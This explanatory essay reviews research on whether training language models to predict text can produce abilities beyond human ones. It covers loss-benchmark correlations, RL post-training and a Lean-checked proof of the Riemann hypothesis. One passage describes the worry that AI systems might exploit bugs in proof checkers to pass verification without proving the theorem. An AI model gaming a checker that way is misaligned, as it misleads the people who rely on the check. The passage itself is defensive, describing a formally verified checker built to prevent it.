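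The relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 between average bits per character and average score (−1 would be a perfect line) and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. It was much weaker when the text didn't match the subject of the test, for example when the researchers compared maths scores with loss on ordinary web pages. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the maths comparison because those models had apparently been trained on some of the test material and scored better than their loss would suggest.

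In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a different curve for programming. They tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on several programming languages and on tasks such as repairing and explaining code. The logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, was roughly linear in loss, with a correlation of −0.956. Equal reductions in loss therefore multiplied the score by about the same factor, so within the range tested, later reductions added more points than earlier ones. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score above 100 per cent.

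These results are compatible with the calculation about one token in 10,000. Larger models with more data usually improve at style, knowledge and reasoning together, so their average loss indicates their general quality. Better reasoning may still account for little of the reduction in loss. If a developer improved only a model's style, its loss would fall without its maths scores rising, and loss would no longer predict those scores.

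### Abilities that appear below a threshold

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues removed many of the differences between models by training more than 30 of their own, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

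On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and choosing how an everyday situation continues, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two sets of maths word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Such a jump can be an illusion, because a multiple-choice score doesn't rise when a model only gets closer to the right answer. The researchers therefore also measured the probability that models gave to the right option on the exam questions, and it too stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

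The models' loss fell for a long time without any visible gain on the harder tests, and then fairly small further reductions brought large gains. Skills beyond human ability could emerge below a further threshold that no model has reached. But Du and colleagues warn that more thresholds may not exist, and nobody could have inferred the one at a loss of 2.2 from the scores of weaker models. That figure applies only to their tokenizer and text.

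### When equal loss means equal ability

Other researchers have tried to predict one loss from another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a simple formula connects a model's loss on its training text with its loss on a test:

L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

Each E is the lowest loss that models trained on that text approach as they grow, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints saved while training different models to test what determines this curve. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, and changing model size had almost none. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, made little difference.

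The test loss in this work measures how well a model predicts the wording of the right answer, which is easier to improve than its ability to choose that answer. One Mamba model followed the formula on a set of difficult science questions, although it never beat chance on them. A model that gets better at predicting scientific prose will give a higher probability to the right answer, but also to the wrong ones.

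Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between equal loss and equal ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence", and assume that it holds as long as the training text stays the same. It fails easily when the text changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. On one reading test, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether the loss was measured on web pages or computer code.

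Models trained on the same text to the same loss can still differ in ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but three of the five groups included a model that did worse than another with higher loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports a similar effect on three artificial sources of text. At the same loss, larger models' internal representations were more useful for other tasks, by 2.0 to 6.9 per cent.

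According to Du and colleagues, the theory in the 2022 paper applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and large language models were still far from it. But models close to the minimum are the relevant ones for perfect prediction. Two such models with the same loss could have very different abilities, since one could have 45 reasoning skills that the other lacks but predict style worse by 0.01 nats, which would cancel the gain. The ambiguity disappears only at the minimum itself, because a single set of probabilities achieves it.

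### Training on selected tokens

If difficult tokens matter more than their share of the loss suggests, developers could concentrate training on them. Simply choosing the tokens with the highest loss would mostly select noise. *Rho-1* (2024) uses a second model to avoid this. The researchers first trained a reference model on high-quality text, then gave every training token the score

score = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

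A stranger's phone number has a high loss under both models, so its score is low. A step in a calculation that only the reference model predicts well gets a high score. The main model takes all the text as input but learns only from the highest-scoring tokens. With this method, accuracy on maths tests rose by up to 30 percentage points after training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Training only on selected tokens can make learning to reason reduce the average loss more than learning style does. Suppose a developer trains on only 1 per cent of tokens, including all the ones that take reasoning. One selected token in 100 then takes reasoning, so learning to do it reduces the average loss on selected tokens by 0.022 nats, compared with 0.01 nats from style. But the method finds only what the reference model can already predict. A token that no existing model can predict will get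 a low score even if a more capable reasoner could work it out, so Rho-1's scores can't identify text that takes superhuman skill.

### Reasoning before predicting

Another approach has the model write out its reasoning before predicting each difficult token. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on solutions to competition maths problems, rewarding it when its prediction matched the text. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict, so that the larger one didn't reason at length about easy ones.

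On the most difficult group of tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4 per cent for the original model, predicting directly, to 23.8 per cent. On the easiest group, it rose from 41.6 to 45.1 per cent. The gain was about 3.5 percentage points in both groups, which is proportionally larger for the difficult tokens. Some of it may have come from practice on this kind of text rather than from the reasoning. More than three quarters of the guesses on the difficult group were still wrong, and many of those tokens may just reflect the writer's choice of words.

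Before this training, reasoning made the original model's predictions far worse. When the researchers prompted it to reason first, it got only 1.4 per cent of the difficult tokens right, apparently because it worked on solving the maths problem instead of predicting how the text would continue. Predicting what mathematicians write draws on mathematical ability but is a different skill.

This method takes a lot of computation. The model wrote eight attempts for every token it trained on. If each attempt were 1,000 tokens long, a figure chosen for illustration, the model would have to write 8,000 tokens to learn from one. Ordinary training learns from every token in a passage at once, in a single pass through the network. Generating eight attempts per token for trillions of tokens would take too much computation, so the method depends on choosing the right tokens.

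In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia used a reward that is closer to the subject of prediction. They rewarded each piece of reasoning by

log P(next token | text, reasoning) − log P(next token | text)

which is the amount by which the reasoning reduced the log loss. This works on ordinary text, since it requires no answer key. The average score of a 12-billion-parameter model on maths and science tests rose from 43 to 61 per cent. So predicting text can teach a model useful reasoning when it has room to reason. But people wrote those tests and knew the answers, so the result doesn't indicate whether the same reward would lead beyond human ability.

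### Separating skill from trivia and noise

On every benchmark in this section, a model with a perfect score would only have matched the people who wrote the answers. To find out whether reducing the remaining loss would require superhuman skill, researchers would have to look at the tokens where that loss occurs.

Researchers could begin by varying the information and reasoning time a model gets. If a token's loss disappears when the model can look things up, the loss came from missing trivia. If the loss falls when the model gets more time to reason but no new information, it came from a lack of skill. If neither helps, the token may be noise, or predicting it may take a skill the model lacks, as with the cellular automaton whose patterns no trained network could predict. Epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed, wouldn't separate trivia from skill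 because it counts both.

Researchers could rule out noise by choosing tokens that the earlier text completely determines, such as the constant at the end of a long derivation in a new mathematics paper whose abstract doesn't state it. Such a token has zero entropy, so a good enough reasoner could reduce the loss on it to zero. Specialists would get the same pages, a week and the usual software, and would state their own probabilities. If a base model trained only on older text consistently gave the right constants a higher probability than the specialists did, its predictions would show a skill that they lack. The researchers would still have to check that the model hadn't just learned which constants are common, by altering the derivation so that the answer changes and seeing whether the prediction changes with it.

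None of the studies above made such a comparison. A few hundred tokens would be enough, because a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is obvious when only those tokens are averaged.

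## Whether a better predictor writes better answers

A base model might give a high probability to the right constant at the end of a derivation and still write a wrong number when someone asks for the constant directly. It predicts how a page would continue, and questions on the web often get poor answers.

If we draw documents at random from a calibrated ideal predictor, they have every property as often as the documents people write. Where people answer a question correctly 57.5 per cent of the time, so does the predictor. A weaker model could be right more often or less often than that, and perfecting its predictions would bring it to the human rate from either side. (Always taking the most probable answer can do better, as the chess experiments showed.)

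Better prediction can make particular answers much better or much worse. For example, a question with one right answer and one popular wrong one might appear equally often in textbooks, where the answer given is right 95 per cent of the time, and on a forum, where it is right only 20 per cent of the time. A model that can't distinguish the two settings predicts best by assigning the right answer a probability of 57.5 per cent in both, for an average loss of 0.98 bits. A model that can distinguish them assigns it 95 per cent in textbooks and 20 per cent on the forum, which reduces the average loss to 0.50 bits. Someone who asks the second model in the style of the forum gets the right answer much less often than they would from the first, while someone who imitates the textbook nearly always gets it.

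Training for prediction can also leave a model unable to write a hash followed by the phrase it came from, which any person with a computer can do by picking the phrase first. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discuss whether a network could do the same internally, by choosing a phrase, computing its hash and then writing both. Training would discourage this because the chosen phrase would almost never be the one in the actual document. Putting high probability on its hash would give a much higher loss than spreading probability evenly over the 16 possible characters, which gives a loss of four bits per character. The trained model therefore writes a random-looking hash and then an unrelated phrase.

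### What all the documents imply together

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", janus argues that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by what all the documents together imply about the world that produced them, not by the ability of the most capable author. janus concedes that this knowledge may be hard to extract.

The essay distinguishes the model, which it calls a simulator, from the characters in the text the model writes. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a rock and a person alike. A model that can predict an expert can also predict a fool, so a character's ability is only a lower bound on the model's. For example, when the chess network Maia-2 predicted a novice's blunder, its activations contained most of the information needed to find the best move.

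The doctors' case histories and the simulated experts' paragraphs each implied a conclusion that none of their authors knew, but that a reader could infer from the text in only a step or two.

But "imply" covers far more than that. The axioms in a textbook imply every theorem that anyone could prove from them, but a mathematician who owns the book still has to find the proofs. This limit is so high that we can infer almost nothing from it about what a model with finite computation will reach. Prediction also doesn't require working out consequences that never affect what anyone writes. The janus claim is a good answer to people who think the best author sets a ceiling, but forecasting what a model will learn from prediction also requires the evidence in the previous sections about which conclusions lower the loss, and by how much.

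### The true continuation of an unanswered question

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in an August 2025 essay that even a model that had learned such things wouldn't write them down. His example is a page that begins "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Nobody has solved this problem, and people often write that it is unsolved. If a model had worked out the solution, giving it here would be a wrong prediction, because the actual page continues with somebody's opinion.

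A more elaborate prompt may not help. One could write that the year is 2050 and that what follows is a textbook on how people solved alignment. Millidge says that such text today comes from discussions of prompting and some very strange forums. The better the predictor, the more reliably it will continue the prompt as text from those sources.

Millidge adds that a worse predictor might be more useful here. Children learning English go through a stage of saying "goed" before they learn the exceptions. A model might similarly extend the pattern of expert writing beyond anything in its data, then lose this ability as its predictions improved. Sutskever's proposal to ask a model for the words of an imaginary genius depends on this kind of overextension. Millidge's suggestion is an untested conjecture, but a calibrated ideal predictor would by definition not overextend at all.

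How much this argument excludes depends on the population of documents. A web crawler can't collect a real textbook from 2050 next year, so an ideal predictor of next year's pages would assign zero probability to a page being one. But the crawler can collect next month's issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Given the title and methods of a paper in that issue, an ideal predictor would write each possible result in proportion to its chance of being the real one. A prompt can therefore elicit what a predictor has learned about a question if some recognisable kind of document answers that question correctly. For an unsolved problem, such documents exist only if the population includes text written after somebody solves it.

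If the right answer has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ after the plain question, a prompt has to supply about 40 bits of evidence, multiplying the answer's odds by about a trillion, to make it as likely as all the others combined. Millidge points out that writing such a prompt might take almost enough knowledge to derive the answer. Drawing a trillion answers would also work, but only for someone who could recognise the right one.

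People can use what a predictor has learned without relying on the text it writes. In the "White wins" example, someone could find the brilliant move by comparing the predicted chances of winning after each move. Researchers can also read a network's activations or retrain its last layer, as they did with Maia-2. But those researchers already had the best moves to train it on, and nobody has the right answers to unsolved problems.

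The same difficulty affects training a model on examples of questions and good answers. Millidge describes this as giving the model a new character to predict, one who always answers. The character knows roughly what the writers of the examples knew, so if asked how to solve alignment, it will probably reply that the problem is hard and experts disagree. Such training can stop a model from repeating a popular misconception that the writers don't share, but it gives the model no reason to state something that none of them believe.

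Millidge concludes that better prediction at first makes a model more truthful but later stops doing so, as further progress goes into modelling people's mistakes more exactly. The forum example shows how this can happen, but also that the same progress can improve the textbook answers. His conclusion therefore applies most clearly to subjects with no reliable documents.

### When two causes fit the same text

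Millidge also objects that many different explanations may fit the same documents, and that a predictor can't distinguish between them from more documents of the same kind.

For example, suppose half of the people in a set of health records take a vitamin. Of those who take it, 10 per cent catch a cold in a given month, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Perhaps the vitamin halves the risk, or perhaps it does nothing and people who look after themselves both take vitamins and catch fewer colds. Each record has the same probability under either explanation, so a predictor of the records could be perfect without knowing which explanation is true, but someone who asks whether to start taking the vitamin needs to know.

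A trial that assigned the vitamin at random would show which explanation is right. If the vitamin works, 10 per cent of the group taking it and 20 per cent of the other group will catch colds. If it doesn't, the rate will be 15 per cent in both. Before seeing any results, an ideal predictor that considers the explanations equally likely would put the chance of a cold at 12.5 per cent for a participant taking the vitamin and 17.5 per cent for one not taking it. Greater intelligence would not improve these estimates without other relevant evidence. The remaining uncertainty is part of the entropy of the report on the trial.

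This limits what a predictor can learn from reading, but probably less than the example suggests, because people publish their experiments. A predictor of medical journals can learn from millions of trials, including many in which a promising correlation turned out to mean nothing. It can use them to judge which kinds of correlation usually hold up.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that even a model that predicts human text superbly will go wrong when it writes at length. The model learned from text that people wrote, but in a long answer it has to continue its own text. Each error makes that text a little less like anything in its training data, which makes the next error more likely.

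A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who agrees with LeCun gives the calculation. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A model that makes one error per thousand tokens writes a flawless 1,000-token answer 37 per cent of the time, and a flawless 10,000-token answer once in 22,000 attempts. Halving the error rate only doubles the length it can write with the same chance of making no errors. The commenter had tried to get ChatGPT to play chess against Stockfish in 2023, and it never finished a game without making an illegal move. It might write that a player had captured the queen when no one had, and then continue as though the capture had happened.

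The formula assumes that every error is permanent. If a model that has gone wrong instead has a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each further token, then in the long run it will be in error e/(e + 0.1) of the time, or about 1 per cent, however long the answer is. So the objection depends much more on whether models can recover than on how often they make errors.

The commenter based this doubt on an example from robotics. A robot that learns only by copying an expert driver never sees how to get back onto the road, because the expert never leaves it. Books likewise don't contain a language model's mistakes followed by corrections, and the commenter thought nobody would ever write enough of them. Others replied that a user can ask the model to check and improve its answer, and that models that reason in writing already correct some of their own mistakes. One of them noted that the problem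 comes from the training data, not from writing one token at a time. Chatbots, unlike base models, also train on conversations in which their own turns are marked.

The commenter also tried to make the argument precise. Let p be the true distribution of text and q the model's, with H for entropy and D for KL divergence, all per token. Text that the model writes then has, on average, a log loss under the true distribution of

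H(q) + D(q‖p)

compared with H(p) for text that people write. If the first quantity is larger, the model's text becomes exponentially less probable than human text as it gets longer. The commenter argues that H(q) must be at least H(p), because a model uses less context than an ideal predictor. That is true for a calibrated model with a short memory, but an overconfident model can have a lower entropy than the real text. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, real sequences have a loss of 0.47 bits per flip. A model that writes only heads produces sequences with a loss of 0.15 bits, which makes them *more* probable than typical real ones, although anybody could tell that they are fake. How probable a text is therefore says little about whether it is any good.

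The calibrated ideal predictor avoids LeCun's problem because the chain rule guarantees that the documents it writes have the right probabilities at any length. It has a related problem, which is that one mistake makes others more likely. Suppose 90 per cent of writers are careful and make a mistake in one line out of 100, while the rest make one in every five. At the start of a document, the chance of a mistake in the next line is 2.9 per cent. After one mistake, the writer is probably careless, and the chance rises to 14 per cent. A predictor that writes a wrong line should therefore give further mistakes a higher probability, just as it should when predicting the homework of a pupil who forgets to carry the one. Only a predictor good enough to distinguish the two kinds of writer would behave this way.

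### What training on single tokens guarantees about longer passages

Cao and Vempala prove a theorem that bears directly on LeCun's objection. They ask whether a model that has learned only to predict the next token will also write convincing passages of k tokens.

The standard uses a test that receives a real document up to some point, followed by k further tokens from either the document or the model, and outputs 1 or 0. A test could, for example, check grammar or whether a calculation is right. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens and for the real ones, averaged over documents and positions. The theorem states that, for any chosen ε and k, minimising next-token loss can produce a model against which no test of limited size and running time has an advantage greater than ε.

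The proof turns a successful test into a way of improving the model. If a test flags the model's passages more often than real ones, with an advantage of α, one can multiply the probability of each flagged passage by e^(−α) and rescale the rest. This lowers the loss by at least

α² / 4k

nats per token. So if a model's loss can't fall by that much, no such test exists. In the procedure, one trains a network and then a slightly larger one, which has room for a correction of this kind. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k, one keeps the smaller. With a randomly chosen starting size, two networks are enough at least 90 per cent of the time. For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token. Nobody has to know what the tests are.

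A simpler argument would use the excess loss, since the paper also shows that

advantage ≤ √(k × excess loss per token / 2)

With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, this limits the advantage to 0.1 for two tokens and 0.5 for fifty, and from 200 tokens on it no longer rules out a perfect test. This is a more careful version of LeCun's point that small errors add up. The main theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't require a small excess loss. For instance, a model may have a large excess loss on ciphertext and still pass every feasible test.

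The conditions are demanding, however. The theorem is about recurrent networks, which carry a working memory from token to token, while most language models are transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. And although the size of the network stays reasonable, its running time may not. The bound is the test's running time multiplied by

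(k × 2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²)

For 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, this number has more than 300,000 digits, even if we take the unspecified constant in the exponent to be 1. Given the results on cryptography, it had to be very large. A small program can check an answer by multiplying two primes, so a model that passes every small test on pages about prime factors must be able to factor, and that much time is enough to do it.

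Each test also starts from text that a person wrote, so the model reads at most k tokens of its own output. The size of the network doesn't depend on the document's length, which is a real advance, given the worry that errors grow with length. But to cover an answer of 10,000 tokens, k would have to be 10,000, which would increase the running time.

Moreover, the model matches the training text, including its mistakes. Cao and Vempala give the example of a collection of mathematical derivations that a small network can check, and conclude that a model trained on them would write correct ones. This holds if the derivations in the collection are correct. If one in ten contains a mistake, a model that nearly always got them right would fail the test, because its derivations would contain fewer mistakes than those in the collection.

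### Rewarding right answers

Post-training can replace the test of whether a passage looks human with a test of whether it is right. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original probabilities. The best possible result under such a penalty is

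P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β determines how strong the penalty is. This has the same form as the correction in Cao and Vempala's proof, with a different test in the exponent. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). With a factor of 1,000, a base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time would come to solve it 91 per cent of the time.

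In this example, prediction had already taught the model how to find the answer, and the reward only made it write the answer more often. Researchers can check for this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after post-training. A base model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If base models catch up in this way on nearly every problem, post-training mostly draws out what they had already learned. If the post-trained model solves some problems that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets, post-training has added something. A higher average score, such as the one Hatamizadeh and colleagues reported for their method, is consistent with both explanations.

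The distinction becomes less clear for long answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, or effectively never. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the long one 35 per cent of the time. It can now solve problems that the base model couldn't, although no single step was new to it. People who say that reinforcement learning adds ability and people who say that it only draws ability out could both cite this result. For someone who wants the problem solved, the result is a new ability. The result matters to the claim about prediction because all ten steps came from predicting text.

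In the 2023 debate, Christiano contrasted predicting an outcome directly with predicting a person who reasons about it. His comment concerns how much a model gains from reasoning steps it copied from people. Writing out the intermediate step helped Abreu and colleagues' models answer questions that no expert could. But reasoning first made Dong and colleagues' model worse at predicting text until they trained it for that purpose. Copied reasoning helps a model answer correctly, which is a different goal from predicting text.

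Millidge regards reinforcement learning as prediction on data that the model keeps producing and improving. On this view, the model is limited by the quality of the checking and no longer by the people who wrote the original data. It can go beyond human ability where someone can reliably recognise a right answer that nobody could have written, but the process stalls where nobody can recognise one.

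### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is such a subject, because a computer can check a complete formal proof that no one understands. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude".

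The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

Claude's 17 million correct lines are hard to reconcile with the idea that small errors make long outputs almost certain to fail. If each line had had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of getting them all right would have been about one in 24 million. But Claude wrote them over months of repeated work under expert guidance, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Errors could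 be found and repaired during those months, which the formula (1 − e)ⁿ doesn't account for. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

The reliability of the checkers matters as much as the ability of the model. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that as AI systems wrote longer Lean proofs, some people began to worry that a system might exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. He hadn't seen one do so unless someone asked it to, but AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. He therefore wrote one of the checkers used in November, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Training a model to predict text leads it to write what people would write, true or not, while rewarding it for passing a check leads it to write whatever passes. The check can now be made almost perfect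 in mathematics, but not for a business plan or a theory of history.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a broader conclusion from Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. The claim about testable tasks agrees with Millidge's view of what limits reinforcement learning, but one proof, with an expert involved throughout, is limited evidence for so wide a range of tasks.

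The result shows that a system that began by predicting human text can help produce something no human had managed. It doesn't show how much prediction, post-training, months of computation and Alpöge himself each contributed. A commenter on Nardo's post imagined a page whose heading announced a thoroughly checked proof of the hypothesis. A real proof could now follow that heading, and future models may be trained on it.
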